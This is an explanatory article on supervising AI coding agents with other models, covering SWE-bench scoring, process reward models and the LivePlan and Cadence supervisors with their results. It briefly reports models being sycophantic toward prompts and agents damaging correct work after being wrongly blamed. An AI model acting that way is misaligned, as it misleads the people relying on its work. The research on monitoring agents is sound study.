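# Step-by-step supervision of AI coding agents by other AI agents

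## Coding agents, end-of-task tests and supervisors

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out software tasks on its own by reading files, editing code and running commands. Programmers give such agents bug reports and feature requests, and one task can take dozens of steps. Researchers usually judge the result only at the end, by running automated tests on the finished code. Step-by-step supervision adds a supervisor, a second program or model that watches the agent's work and gives feedback before the task is finished. Researchers also call the supervisor a monitor, critic, advisor or observer.

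An agent that misreads a bug at step 10 may spend the next forty steps building on the mistake, and a failed test at the end comes too late to help. A supervisor that checks each step could catch the mistake earlier, but it is usually a fallible model too. It costs money to run, and its bad advice can spoil work that was going well. Whether supervision is worthwhile depends on how often it rescues a failing run and how often it ruins a sound one.

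### The agent loop

A coding agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open files or run programs itself, so the software around it, called the scaffold, does this. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's agent Codex. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Because the scaffold keeps the earlier text each time it extends the prompt, advice that a supervisor adds stays in the prompt for later steps.

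Many agents also write out some reasoning before they act. The pattern comes from *ReAct* (2022), which interleaved the two in one stream of text. A thought leaves the outside world as it was and brings no result back, whereas an action can change files and always returns something to read. One thought, one action and one result make up a step. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Cadence*, a paper that presents a supervisor of that name, write a run of n steps as

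τ = ⟨(t₁, a₁, o₁), (t₂, a₂, o₂), …, (tₙ, aₙ, oₙ)⟩

where tᵢ is the thought, aᵢ the action and oᵢ the observation, meaning whatever the scaffold sends back. In a bug fix, t₁ might be a guess that the fault lies in the date parser, a₁ the command that opens the parser's file, and o₁ the contents of the file. Papers call the record of a run a trajectory.

A supervisor that looks at step k has only the run so far to go on. If it looks before the scaffold executes the action, oₖ does not yet exist. When it gives written guidance gₖ and lets the step go ahead, the guidance enters the sequence as an extra message:

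τ′ = ⟨…, (tₖ, aₖ, oₖ), gₖ, (tₖ₊₁, aₖ₊₁, oₖ₊₁), …⟩

The agent then produces every later step from this altered record.

The amount of work in a step varies between scaffolds. Mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command line, while Moatless offers 11 structured tools and can execute several tool calls in one turn. Wang and colleagues ran both with the same underlying model and no supervisor, and counted an average of 53 steps per task in mini-swe-agent and 25 in Moatless. A supervisor that checks every five steps would therefore review rather different amounts of work in the two scaffolds.

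### How SWE-bench scores a task

Most of the research on supervisors measures success on SWE-bench, a collection of real programming tasks from the code-hosting site GitHub. An issue is a bug report or feature request. A pull request is a proposed set of changes, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. They selected merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, then separated each into a fix and a set of tests. They ran the tests with and without the fix and kept only the candidates in which the fix made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

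The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It does not receive the tests. Once it has handed in its changes, the scoring program restores the original code, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's changes and runs everything. Two groups of tests count:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass with the developers' own fix. They check whether the agent solved the problem in the issue.
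- Pass-to-pass tests passed already and have to keep passing. They check that the agent broke nothing else.

A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. A missing test counts as a failure. The task also fails if the program cannot apply the agent's changes to the code, even after one automatic attempt to repair the changes. An agent that passes 59 of 60 tests scores the same as one that did nothing. According to *AgentLens*, this pass-or-fail signal dominates the evaluation of coding agents. The resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved.

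The best model that Jimenez and colleagues tested in 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. It worked without a loop, from a single prompt containing files that a search program had picked out. Research on supervision often uses three later versions of the benchmark. Lite is a subset of 300 more self-contained tasks, which Jimenez and colleagues made for cheaper testing. Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers judged clear and solvable. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 of the original tasks for it, though Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Pro, which Deng and Da (2025) present in *SWE-Bench Pro*, has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Some of the tasks could take a professional hours or days, and the benchmark's creators keep part of it private so that the answers do not leak into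 training data.

Resolve rates from different versions are not comparable, and the choice of model affects them at least as much as the version does. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) ran three models on Verified without a supervisor, all in the SWE-agent scaffold. MiniMax-M2.5 resolved 74.2% of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash resolved 37.8%, so a supervisor has far more failures to work on with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

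### One run: Django issue 11179

Wang and colleagues give an example from Django, a Python framework for building websites. A Django program represents a database record as an object, and each saved object has a primary key that identifies its record. Deleting the object should clear this key, but in issue 11179, the key stayed in place if no other records depended on the object.

Django deletes objects through a standard path or, if they have no dependencies, a fast path. The agent added code to clear the key but put it on the standard path. Objects like those in the issue take the fast path, so the new code would never run for them. The agent then proposed to submit.

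In the notation above, the submission was the action aₖ, and the scaffold had not yet executed it. The supervisor compared the proposed fix with the issue, found the mismatch and blocked the submission. It discarded the step and told the agent to put the logic on the fast path. The agent did so, and its new version resolved the issue. Without a supervisor, the same agent submitted a faulty patch and failed the task.

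The end-of-task tests could also reject the faulty version, but only after the run was over, and the agent would not have learned about the second path from a failed test. The supervisor had no access to the tests, so it had to work out from the code and the agent's edits that the fix was in the wrong place, which is harder than running a test. Wang and colleagues picked this success as an illustration, but if the supervisor had misread Django's deletion code, it could have blocked a correct fix in the same way.

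### Judging steps and judging outcomes

The contrast between the two ways of judging predates coding agents and comes from work on teaching language models mathematics. Researchers there distinguish outcome supervision, which gives feedback on the final answer, from process supervision, which gives feedback on each step of the reasoning.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using grade-school word problems. They trained one model only on whether its final answers were right, and another to imitate complete solutions that people had written. The two models got similar shares of answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. But among solutions with correct answers, human raters found a faulty step in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of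 the second's. The raters disagreed often enough to make these figures rough. In one example of a faulty step, a man uses 6 face masks a day, and the question is how many he uses every two days. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and got the correct answer, 12, so a check on the answer alone would have missed the error.

A year later Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, at OpenAI, found a clear advantage for process supervision on harder, competition-style problems. They paid people to mark individual steps as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and collected about 800,000 such labels across 75,000 solutions. From these they trained a process reward model, a model that gives each step a score, in this case the probability that the step is correct. Multiplying the probabilities gives a score for the whole solution:

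score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

"Let's Verify Step by Step" compared two reward models. The process model scores a solution by multiplying the estimated probabilities that each step is correct, so one doubtful step is enough to lower the score. The outcome model predicts only whether the final answer is right. Each model chose the best of many generated solutions to each problem. The process model's choices were correct on 78.2% of a held-out set of problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, its choices were correct on 72.9% of problems, against 63.8% for the outcome model.

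The two reward models had learned from different data, so that comparison was not entirely fair. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated it with smaller models and identical solutions, which the large process model labelled in place of humans. Process supervision again did better. Lightman and colleagues had also used a stronger base model, harder problems and much more human feedback than Uesato and colleagues, which may explain why the earlier study found so little difference in final answers.

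Human labels are expensive, so the next development was a method that doesn't need them. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes this method, Math-Shepherd, which estimates the quality of a step by having a model continue from it several times and checking the final answers. If six of eight continuations end correctly, the step might get a score of 0.75. This score estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer from that step, whereas Lightman's labellers judged whether the step itself was right.

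Supervising coding agents requires something closer to a forecast of whether each step will lead to success. A line of algebra is right or wrong on its own terms, but opening a file that turns out to be irrelevant is hardly an error and may be a sensible way to rule something out. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut for agents in general, so researchers have to estimate it from what eventually happens. Uesato and colleagues expected the correctness of steps and outcomes to agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere, because a wrong step there usually spoils the answer. Results from mathematics may therefore overstate how well this method works in other fields.

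Early systems used the scores to rank finished solutions, and later ones used them to steer solutions still in progress, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) describes two systems that apply the idea to agents. Web-Shepherd scores steps in web browsing against a checklist of subgoals, and SWE-PRM uses an existing commercial model to judge the steps of a software agent. Dihan (2026), in *SWE-Shepherd*, then trained a model to score a coding agent's individual actions. At each step, the model scores several candidate actions and the agent takes the highest-scoring one. Uesato and colleagues had tried nearly the same method in early experiments on word problems, where choosing step by step gave slightly worse final answers than choosing among complete solutions.

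Their rule of thumb was to use outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback for the rest. Programming has tests, but the agent can't use the hidden tests while it is working, and they don't cover everything that matters in a piece of code. A supervisor could therefore help, if it can judge an unfinished run well enough.

### Four design choices

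The designer of a supervisor has to decide what it reads, when it checks the run, how it may intervene, and whether to prompt an existing model or train a new one. Cadence, SWE-Shepherd and LivePlan differ widely in these choices. LivePlan, Liu and colleagues' supervisor, detects trouble with fixed rules and uses a language model only for advice.

| | Cadence | LivePlan | SWE-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|
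| What it reads | The issue, its own recent guidance, the steps since its last look and the proposed action | A graph of thoughts and actions, plus the sequence of work phases; its advisor reads the issue and recent steps | The issue, the recent steps and each candidate action |
| When it looks | At intervals that change during the run | At every step, before the action | At every step, before the action |
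| What it may do | Add advice, or discard a step and have the agent redo it | Add advice, or block an action | Choose among candidate actions |
| Prompted or trained | Prompted | Fixed rules and a prompted advisor | Trained |

What a supervisor reads limits what it can notice. A graph of actions makes it easy to spot an agent repeating the same steps, but it would not reveal that a fix is on the wrong deletion path in Django. Catching that mistake requires reading the code, which takes a capable model. Calling such a model at every step is expensive, so the choice of what the supervisor reads also affects how often to call it.

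Timing also limits which interventions a supervisor can make, from giving a line of advice to blocking an action. To block an action, the supervisor must review it before it runs, and the agent has to wait. Wang and colleagues contrast this with Wink, an earlier supervisor that works in the background so the agent can continue without waiting. Wink's advice arrives at an unpredictable step, and by then the agent may have moved on.

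A prompted supervisor is quick to set up but depends on the ability of its underlying model. Liu and colleagues consider it a prerequisite that the advisor be stronger than the agent, arguing that an equal one could offer nothing the agent could not have worked out itself. A trained supervisor can be much smaller, but training it takes thousands of steps labelled as good or bad. Dihan used more than 15,000, labelled with hand-written measures of progress such as whether the agent had opened a relevant file. LivePlan's rules need no training data, which makes them the easiest option to start with.

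## Detecting trouble with fixed rules

A short program can detect that an agent is stuck by counting steps and comparing commands, without using a language model. Several agent frameworks include such a program. According to *The cognitive companion* (2026), LangGraph stops an agent after 25 steps by default, and OpenHands has a StuckDetector module that recognises five patterns of stagnation. LivePlan, which Liu and colleagues presented in August 2026, applies similar rules to the whole course of a run. When a rule fires, LivePlan can call its advisor, a stronger language model.

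### A run as a graph and a string

LivePlan keeps two records of each run. The same group introduced both in an earlier paper, *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), to compare thousands of runs automatically.

The first record is a graph called a Graphectory. Every distinct action is a node, and an arrow leads from each action to the next. Two actions share a node only if the command and its arguments are the same. The graph is a simple chain until the agent repeats an action, which adds an arrow back to an existing node. Liu, Chen and colleagues left the agent's thoughts out of the graph because thoughts are hard to tell apart. LivePlan adds them so that it can also catch an agent repeating the same reasoning.

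The second record, the Langutory, is a string of letters for the phases of work. L is localization (finding the cause of the bug), P is patching (editing the code) and V is validation (checking the fix). The letter depends on both the command and what the agent has already done. Running a Python script or editing a test file counts as localization before the first patch and as validation after it. Editing ordinary source code always counts as patching, and submitting has no letter.

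Liu, Chen and colleagues work through a run on Django issue 10973, in which the agent used the SWE-agent scaffold and a small model, Devstral:

| Steps | What the agent did | Phase | Effect on the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Worked its way down to the file client.py | L | Four new nodes |
| 5 | Wrote a test to reproduce the bug | L | One new node |
| 6–8 | Edited client.py line by line | P | Three new nodes |
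| 9–10 | Tried an edit that failed, then tried it again | P | One new node with an arrow to itself |
| 11 | Reopened client.py | L | An arrow back to an earlier node |
| 12 | Edited a different part of the file | P | One new node |
| 13 | Ran the test from step 5 | V | One new node |
| 14–15 | Submitted the patch | None | Two new nodes |

The 15 steps produce 13 nodes, since steps 10 and 11 repeat earlier actions. The string is LLLLLPPPPPLPV, or L₅P₅LPV for short. LivePlan splits localization into navigation (N), which means looking for the bug's likely location, and reproduction (R), which means triggering the bug to confirm it. With those letters, the string would be N₄RP₅NPV.

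An agent using DeepSeek-V3 took only nine steps on the same issue. It spent six steps searching, edited the file once, thought about edge cases and submitted without running a test, which gives L₆P. Both agents resolved the issue.

### The ten warning signs

LivePlan looks for ten signs of trouble. It reads seven of them from the string and three from the graph.

| Warning signs | Pattern | Response |
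|---|---|---|
| Patching before localization; finishing without a patch; submitting before validation | A phase is missing from the string | Block the action |
| Repeated thoughts; repeated actions | The graph contains repeated loops | Block the action |
| Prolonged navigation, reproduction, patching or validation | The string has a long row of one letter | Add advice |
| Revisiting an action | An arrow leads back to an existing node | Add advice |

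By these definitions, the Devstral run would trigger the last sign twice, at step 10, when the agent repeated the failed edit, and at step 11, when it reopened client.py. Its five edits in a row would not count as prolonged patching, because LivePlan's limit is seven steps in one phase. The DeepSeek-V3 run would trigger a blocking sign, because the agent tried to submit before validating. The rule would have stopped a correct patch, though this would probably have added only a few steps to run a test.

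Liu and colleagues block actions that are likely to fail, such as submitting an untested patch. When a warning sign is more ambiguous, they only give advice. For example, an agent that has searched for a long time may be lost, or it may be collecting what it needs to fix a bug that spans several places in the code.

Other research supports this division. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. Agents that gathered context before editing and put more effort into validation succeeded more often. *From Plan to Action* (2026) reports that every agent resolved more issues when it followed the plan in its instructions. Both findings support the rules about skipped phases.

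The evidence for the rules about long phases is weaker. Failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones, but hard tasks also take longer. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, the link between length and failure reversed. They measured whole runs, not single phases, so this doesn't refute LivePlan's rules. But Liu and colleagues based their seven-step limit on the longest stretch in one phase, which averaged 5.64 steps in resolved runs and 7.61 in unresolved ones. Task difficulty could account for some of that gap.

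### What happens when a rule fires

LivePlan goes through the same procedure at every step:

1. The agent proposes a thought and an action. LivePlan adds them provisionally to the graph and the string, and checks the rules before the action runs.
2. If no rule fires, the scaffold executes the action and LivePlan keeps the new entries.
3. If a rule fires, LivePlan selects a stock message for that sign. If the agent has executed at least five steps since the advisor's last message, LivePlan calls the advisor and uses its answer instead.
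4. If the sign is a blocking one, LivePlan throws the proposed step away and gives the agent the advice. The agent then has to propose a new step.
5. If the sign is not a blocking one, the scaffold executes the action and LivePlan adds the advice after it.

LivePlan blocks at most five proposals in a row and then lets the next one through, so that an agent that keeps making blocked proposals cannot stall the run forever. An agent that keeps trying to submit an untested patch will therefore succeed on the sixth attempt.

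LivePlan requires five executed steps between advisor calls. Blocked steps are never executed, so during a series of blocks it can call the advisor at most once, and the agent gets stock messages the rest of the time. The advisor is also unavailable for the first five steps of a run.

The stock messages are general. The one for prolonged navigation gives the agent three options: keep exploring but only in relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, or start editing if it already knows enough. The advisor can be more specific. It receives the issue, the steps since the last rule fired, the previous advice, and the stock message as a hint. It recommends only the next step, because Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid longer plans that could clutter the prompt and restrict the agent.

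One example comes from Ansible, a tool for configuring computers. Without a supervisor, DeepSeek-V3 wrote an incomplete patch, then got stuck writing test scripts that would not run, and gave up at step 55. With LivePlan, the agent started similarly, and the sign for prolonged validation appeared at step 22. The advisor recommended leaving the test scripts alone and going back to the main logic. The agent did so and submitted a correct patch at step 33.

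### The case for separating judging from advising

Liu and colleagues use fixed rules to decide whether a run is in trouble, and leave the advisor only to suggest a remedy, because they argue that judging and advising conflict. A model that has to both diagnose and correct a run is "incentivized to find a problem", they write, and may find one in a run that was going well. They connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with whatever a prompt implies. A fixed rule avoids this bias and always gives the same result for the same run.

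In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models short programs, each with a description of what it should do. On average, the models rejected 41.9% of the correct programs when asked only whether each program met its description, and 60.7% when also asked to explain and fix any fault.

Those figures turned out to be too high. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models and found that some of the "correct" programs were faulty. In one of the three collections, the checking code had never run its tests. On Farrag's audited set, false rejections rose from 10.6% to 16.0%. After a further check of the labels, the rise was from 3.7% to 5.9%. Asking for a fix does seem to make a model more critical, but the effect is much smaller in current models than Jin and Chen's results suggest.

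Even a low false-alarm rate matters if a supervisor checks often. If a model wrongly faulted sound work at 5.9% of checks, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over seven checks would be 1 − 0.941⁷, or about 35%. At 3.7%, it would be about 23%. Farrag's reviewers read short, finished programs, so these rates are only a rough guide to an agent's run.

False alarms can also do harm. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models tasks in which the agent's correct work was wrongly blamed for a later problem. The worst-affected model damaged the work in 60.06% of runs. The agents in that study could not check the accusation, but a coding agent can often run a test, so a supervisor's mistakes would probably do less harm.

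Separation solves only part of the problem, however. When a rule fires, the advisor gets a prompt that implies something is wrong, which again pushes it to find a fault. The rules also fire in many healthy runs. In Liu and colleagues' unsupervised runs on SWE-bench Verified, 78% showed at least one warning sign, but the three agents still resolved 50% of the tasks on average, so more than half of the successful runs must have shown a warning sign.

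The rules reduce how often the advisor intervenes in a run, but most runs still involve it. On SWE-bench Pro, LivePlan called the advisor in 83% to 94% of runs, depending on the agent, compared with almost all runs for a version that consulted the advisor every five steps. The average number of interventions per run fell more clearly, from 7.38 with that version to 1.47 with LivePlan for MiniMax-M2.5, and from 3.25 to 2.33 for DeepSeek-V3.

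### Results and costs

Liu and colleagues tested LivePlan in SWE-agent on all of SWE-bench Verified and the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.2-Codex advised two of the coding agents, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and MiniMax-M3 advised the third, its predecessor MiniMax-M2.5. On Pro they also ran two reduced versions of LivePlan. One kept the rules but sent only the stock messages, and the other dropped the rules and called the advisor every five steps.

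| Benchmark and agent | No supervisor | Stock messages only | Advisor every five steps | LivePlan | Cost per task without and with LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, DeepSeek-V3 | 21.76% | 25.00% | 28.79% | 34.09% | $0.05, $0.15 |
| Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.17% | 18.94% | 26.14% | 28.41% | $0.78, $1.04 |
| Pro, MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.50% | 54.17% | 54.54% | 57.95% | $0.24, $0.24 |
| Verified, DeepSeek-V3 | 38.20% | – | – | 49.40% | $0.04, $0.08 |
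| Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.80% | – | – | 48.40% | $0.46, $0.58 |
| Verified, MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.20% | – | – | 79.20% | $0.30, $0.25 |

LivePlan raised the resolve rate in all six settings, by 5 to 15 percentage points, while turning only 2 to 12 successes per setting into failures. On Pro it beat both reduced versions and SAGE, which restarts with a new plan after a run finishes. It still beat the reduced versions when Liu and colleagues kept only the tasks that had the same outcome in two unsupervised runs.

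Most of the benefit depends on the advisor. With DeepSeek-V3 on Pro, the stock messages added 3 points and the full system added 12. Wang and colleagues, who tested LivePlan against Cadence, saw a similar gap in the Moatless scaffold, where stock messages added less than 2 points and LivePlan added 11. An agent stuck in a loop may need advice specific to its bug, which a stock message can't provide.

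Stock messages had looked better in the group's earlier results. Liu, Chen and colleagues tried a supervisor with rules and stock messages on 86 tasks where the agent repeatedly got into trouble, and reported gains of 7 to 24 points. However, they counted an unsupervised agent as successful only if it resolved the task in every repeated run, apparently a stricter standard than they applied to the supervised agent. They also tested one of the three models on only 17 tasks.

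It is harder to say how much the rules add. Calling the advisor every five steps, without the rules, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 13 of the 15 points it gained from LivePlan, so for that agent the advice mattered far more than the timing. MiniMax-M2.5 got little more than a third of its gain this way. Because it lacked the rules, the five-step version probably also could not block actions, so the comparison does not separate the effects of better timing and blocking.

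The rules cost almost nothing to run and take a few milliseconds. The advisor costs between $0.01 and $0.06 per task and adds 6 to 40 seconds. Much of the remaining cost comes from changes in the agent's behavior. Without LivePlan, DeepSeek-V3 finished Pro tasks in 16 steps on average, often without validating its patch. LivePlan raised that average to 30 steps, which accounts for most of the extra cost. On Verified, MiniMax-M2.5 instead dropped from 70 steps to 58 and became cheaper.

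Liu and colleagues also report that the share of finished runs with blocking signs fell from 56% to 34% on Pro and from 40% to 14% on Verified. Some of this drop is automatic, because LivePlan removes a blocked step from the record.

The gains were smallest for MiniMax-M2.5, the strongest agent, which rarely triggered the blocking rules. On Pro, LivePlan detected skipped phases in 81% of tasks with DeepSeek-V3 but only 2% with MiniMax-M2.5, and repeated loops in 96% and 10%. *RepoLaunch* (2026) describes a similar change over time, with agents stuck in a loop of failing edits accounting for 23.4% of failures with GPT-4 but less than 4% with recent models. MiniMax-M2.5's 5-point gain is therefore a better guide to how much LivePlan could help current agents than Gemini 2.5 Flash's 15-point gain. The common signs of trouble with MiniMax-M2.5 were long phases and revisited actions, which are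 also the ambiguous ones.

### Faults that leave no pattern

An agent can go through every phase in the right order and still write the wrong patch. Its string might be N₄RPV and its graph a clean chain, so no rule would fire.

Wang and colleagues looked for such cases. They ran LivePlan with mini-swe-agent on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, and 152 runs failed. In 35 of these, or 23%, no rule ever fired, so the agent received no help at all. Two experts read the 35 runs and sorted the mistakes into three classes:

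- **Wrong repair target.** The agent changes the wrong part of the code. The failed fix for Django issue 11179, which put the new logic on the wrong deletion path, is a mistake of this kind.
- **Incorrect repair logic or implementation.** The agent finds the right place but writes faulty code there.
- **Incomplete repair.** The agent fixes part of the problem and leaves the rest.

All three are mistakes about what the code does or should do. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) suggests such mistakes are typical of coding agents. Four in five of the false claims it found in agents' reasoning were about how the existing code worked or what a fix would do. Agents rarely misunderstood the task.

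Mehtiyev and Assunção describe an extreme example from matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. On high-resolution screens, matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution. When a user saves the figure, matplotlib stores the doubled value, then doubles it again after loading the file. The developers' fix takes three lines, but none of the 19 agents found it. Across 12 short tasks that no agent resolved, the best agent opened the right file every time and edited it in ten of them, so a rule that tracks files and phases would have flagged little.

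The figure of 35 probably understates how many faults the rules miss. In the other 117 failed runs at least one rule fired, but it may have been triggered by something harmless, such as a second look at a file, and missed the real mistake. However, any rule that fires can bring in the advisor, which reads the issue and the recent steps and might spot the mistake by itself, in which case the rule does little more than determine when the advisor checks.

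LivePlan may also have helped very little in this test. Wang and colleagues seem to have used GPT-5-mini as the agent, as they did in the rest of their preliminary study. That agent resolved 145 of the 300 tasks without a supervisor, and would have resolved 148 with LivePlan.

Rules also have to fit the scaffold. LivePlan can assign a phase to an action only if someone has defined what each command means. Liu, Chen and colleagues expect updating these definitions for a new agent to take little effort. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) presents a tool for displaying the graphs, with adapters for different frameworks, but the tool still relies on hand-written rules. Wang and colleagues had to write new rules before running LivePlan in Moatless.

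How well the rules fit the agent's tools may matter more than the effort put into them. The structured tools in Moatless make the phases easy to recognise, whereas an agent on mini-swe-agent's command line can search, edit and run tests in many different ways. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, LivePlan resolved 35.33% of the Lite tasks in Moatless, against 30.67% for an advisor that checked every five steps. In mini-swe-agent, LivePlan resolved 26.67% and the five-step advisor 34.00%. Wang and colleagues attribute LivePlan's weaker result in mini-swe-agent to the difficulty of matching shell commands to the rules. The seven-step limit may also need adjusting, since seven steps are over a quarter of an average unsupervised run in Moatless but only about an eighth of one in mini-swe-agent.

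## Choosing when to inspect and whether to stop a step

A supervisor that reads the run with a language model avoids the blind spots of fixed rules, but its designer must decide how often the model inspects the run and what it may do to the step it inspects. Cadence, presented in October 2026, links these decisions by having the supervisor's verdict on one step also set the time of the next inspection.

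### Fixed intervals

The simplest schedule is to inspect every k steps. Wang and colleagues tested this in a preliminary study, using mini-swe-agent with GPT-5-mini on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. At each inspection, GPT-5.2 read the issue and the recent steps and added advice to the agent's prompt, but could not stop a step. They tried intervals of 3, 5, 9 and 15 steps, and split the results by whether the agent had resolved the task without a supervisor (145 tasks) or failed it (155 tasks).

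Frequent checks helped on the 155 tasks the agent had failed. With supervision, it resolved 37 of them (23.87%) when inspected every 3 steps and 22 (14.19%) when inspected every 15. On the 145 tasks it could already do, it resolved at least 88.28% at every interval, so at most 17 successes turned into failures. Inspecting every 15 steps instead of every 3 also cut the tokens per task by about a third, from 0.45 to 0.30 million on the tasks it could already do and from 0.70 to 0.49 million on the rest. The main reason to leave a healthy run alone is therefore to save tokens.

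GPT-5-mini takes about 23 steps per task when it works unsupervised. The supervisor therefore inspects a typical run once at an interval of 15 steps and seven times at an interval of 3, so part of the difference between the two intervals may come from the number of chances to help.

Some of the rescues would also have happened without any supervisor, because an agent's result varies from one attempt to the next. *FLARE* (2026), a paper on another supervisor, reports that with four other models, a plain second attempt resolved 7.80% of the tasks that the first attempt had failed, while new attempts at tasks that had succeeded worked only 75.00% of the time. Wang and colleagues' experiment has no such second attempt for comparison. This variation should affect all four intervals about equally, so it does not explain the trend, but it makes the benefit of sparse checks look larger than it is.

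A supervisor cannot know in advance whether a run is going to fail. Cadence uses its own latest verdict as an estimate.

### Cadence's two verdicts

When Cadence inspects a step, the agent has proposed a thought and an action, but the scaffold has not executed the action. The supervising model returns some guidance and one of two verdicts:

- **Advisory.** The run is on track or has only minor slips. The scaffold executes the action, and Cadence adds the guidance afterwards for the steps to come.
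- **Replacement.** The agent is stuck, is repeating an approach that failed, or is about to make things worse. Cadence discards the thought and the action, and the agent proposes the step again with the guidance in its prompt.

The prompt describes these conditions in general terms. Wang and colleagues left out a list of specific errors because agents differ in which ones they can recover from. One agent may correct a failed edit on its next try, while another may repeat it ten times.

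Cadence has no verdict for staying silent, so even a healthy run receives advice at every inspection. It also has one model both judge the run and advise the agent, two jobs that Liu and colleagues wanted to keep apart in LivePlan. If they are right to worry about models that look for problems, Cadence probably discards some sound steps. The advisory verdict may make this less common, since it lets the model comment without stopping anything.

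After Cadence rejects a step, it lets the agent's next attempt through without checking it and waits for the next scheduled inspection. LivePlan, by contrast, can block five proposals in a row. Under Cadence, the agent cannot get stuck in a series of refusals, but it can repeat a mistake right after the supervisor has pointed it out.

### The schedule

The scheduler keeps one number, the current interval I, and changes it after each verdict:

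after advice: I ← min(I + δ, I_max)

after a discard: I ← I_base

Here δ is the growth step. Wang and colleagues' standard setting has a base interval of 5 steps, a growth step of 2 and a maximum of 20. A run might then go as follows:

| Step inspected | Verdict | New interval | Next inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Advice | 7 | Step 12 |
| 12 | Advice | 9 | Step 21 |
| 21 | Discard | 5 | Step 26 |
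| 26 | Advice | 7 | Step 33 |

If the inspection at step 21 had led to advice instead of a discard, the next inspection would have come at step 32. A run that receives only advice is inspected at steps 5, 12, 21, 32 and 45. That is five inspections in the first 50 steps, compared with ten at a fixed interval of 5. The interval would reach its maximum only at step 96, after eight pieces of advice in a row. In practice, only 1.7% of inspections reached that limit.

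Wang and colleagues cite a 1988 paper on computer network congestion as a precedent. In that paper's method, a sender speeds up gradually while its data gets through and slows down sharply when some is lost. Cadence similarly relaxes gradually and tightens at once.

Such a schedule is weakest when the agent makes a serious mistake soon after a clean inspection. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7. The runs became unrecoverable around step 12, and the first visible sign of failure appeared only around step 16. Under Cadence's schedule, an error at step 7 would go unseen until step 12, when the run may already be unrecoverable. With a fixed interval of 3, the next inspection would be at step 9, but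 it may still miss the error. In the same analysis, monitoring of the unfinished runs detected fewer than 9% of failures before the runs became unrecoverable.

The schedule also has no special rule for submissions. Cadence stopped the faulty Django patch because an inspection fell on the step in which the agent proposed to submit. If the inspection had fallen a step earlier or later, the patch would have gone through. Wang and colleagues suggest holding back a submission until the agent has dealt with every problem on a checklist. They also suggest counting tool calls as well as steps, because in some failed Moatless runs the agent made so many calls per turn that the run ended before the first inspection.

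### Results on SWE-bench Lite

For the main comparison, Wang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the coding agent and GPT-5.2 as the supervisor, and ran all 300 tasks in both scaffolds. The fixed-interval supervisors could only give advice. The token counts include the supervisor's tokens.

| Scaffold and supervisor | Resolve rate | Tokens per task (millions) | Supervisor calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
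| **mini-swe-agent** | | | |
| None | 17.00% | 1.42 | – |
| Every 3 steps | 33.33% | 2.38 | 20.8 |
| Every 5 steps | 34.00% | 1.75 | 10.1 |
| Every 7 steps | 26.33% | 1.33 | 6.0 |
| Rules with stock messages | 24.00% | 1.37 | – |
| LivePlan | 26.67% | 1.47 | 2.2 |
| Cadence | 42.33% | 1.03 | 5.9 |
| **Moatless** | | | |
| None | 24.00% | 0.32 | – |
| Every 3 steps | 33.00% | 0.48 | 9.1 |
| Every 5 steps | 30.67% | 0.39 | 4.6 |
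| Every 7 steps | 31.00% | 0.42 | 3.5 |
| Rules with stock messages | 25.67% | 0.46 | – |
| LivePlan | 35.33% | 0.51 | 2.2 |
| Cadence | 39.67% | 0.48 | 4.0 |

Cadence had the highest resolve rate in both scaffolds. In mini-swe-agent, it resolved 25 more tasks than the five-step supervisor, which came second. In Moatless, it resolved 13 more than LivePlan.

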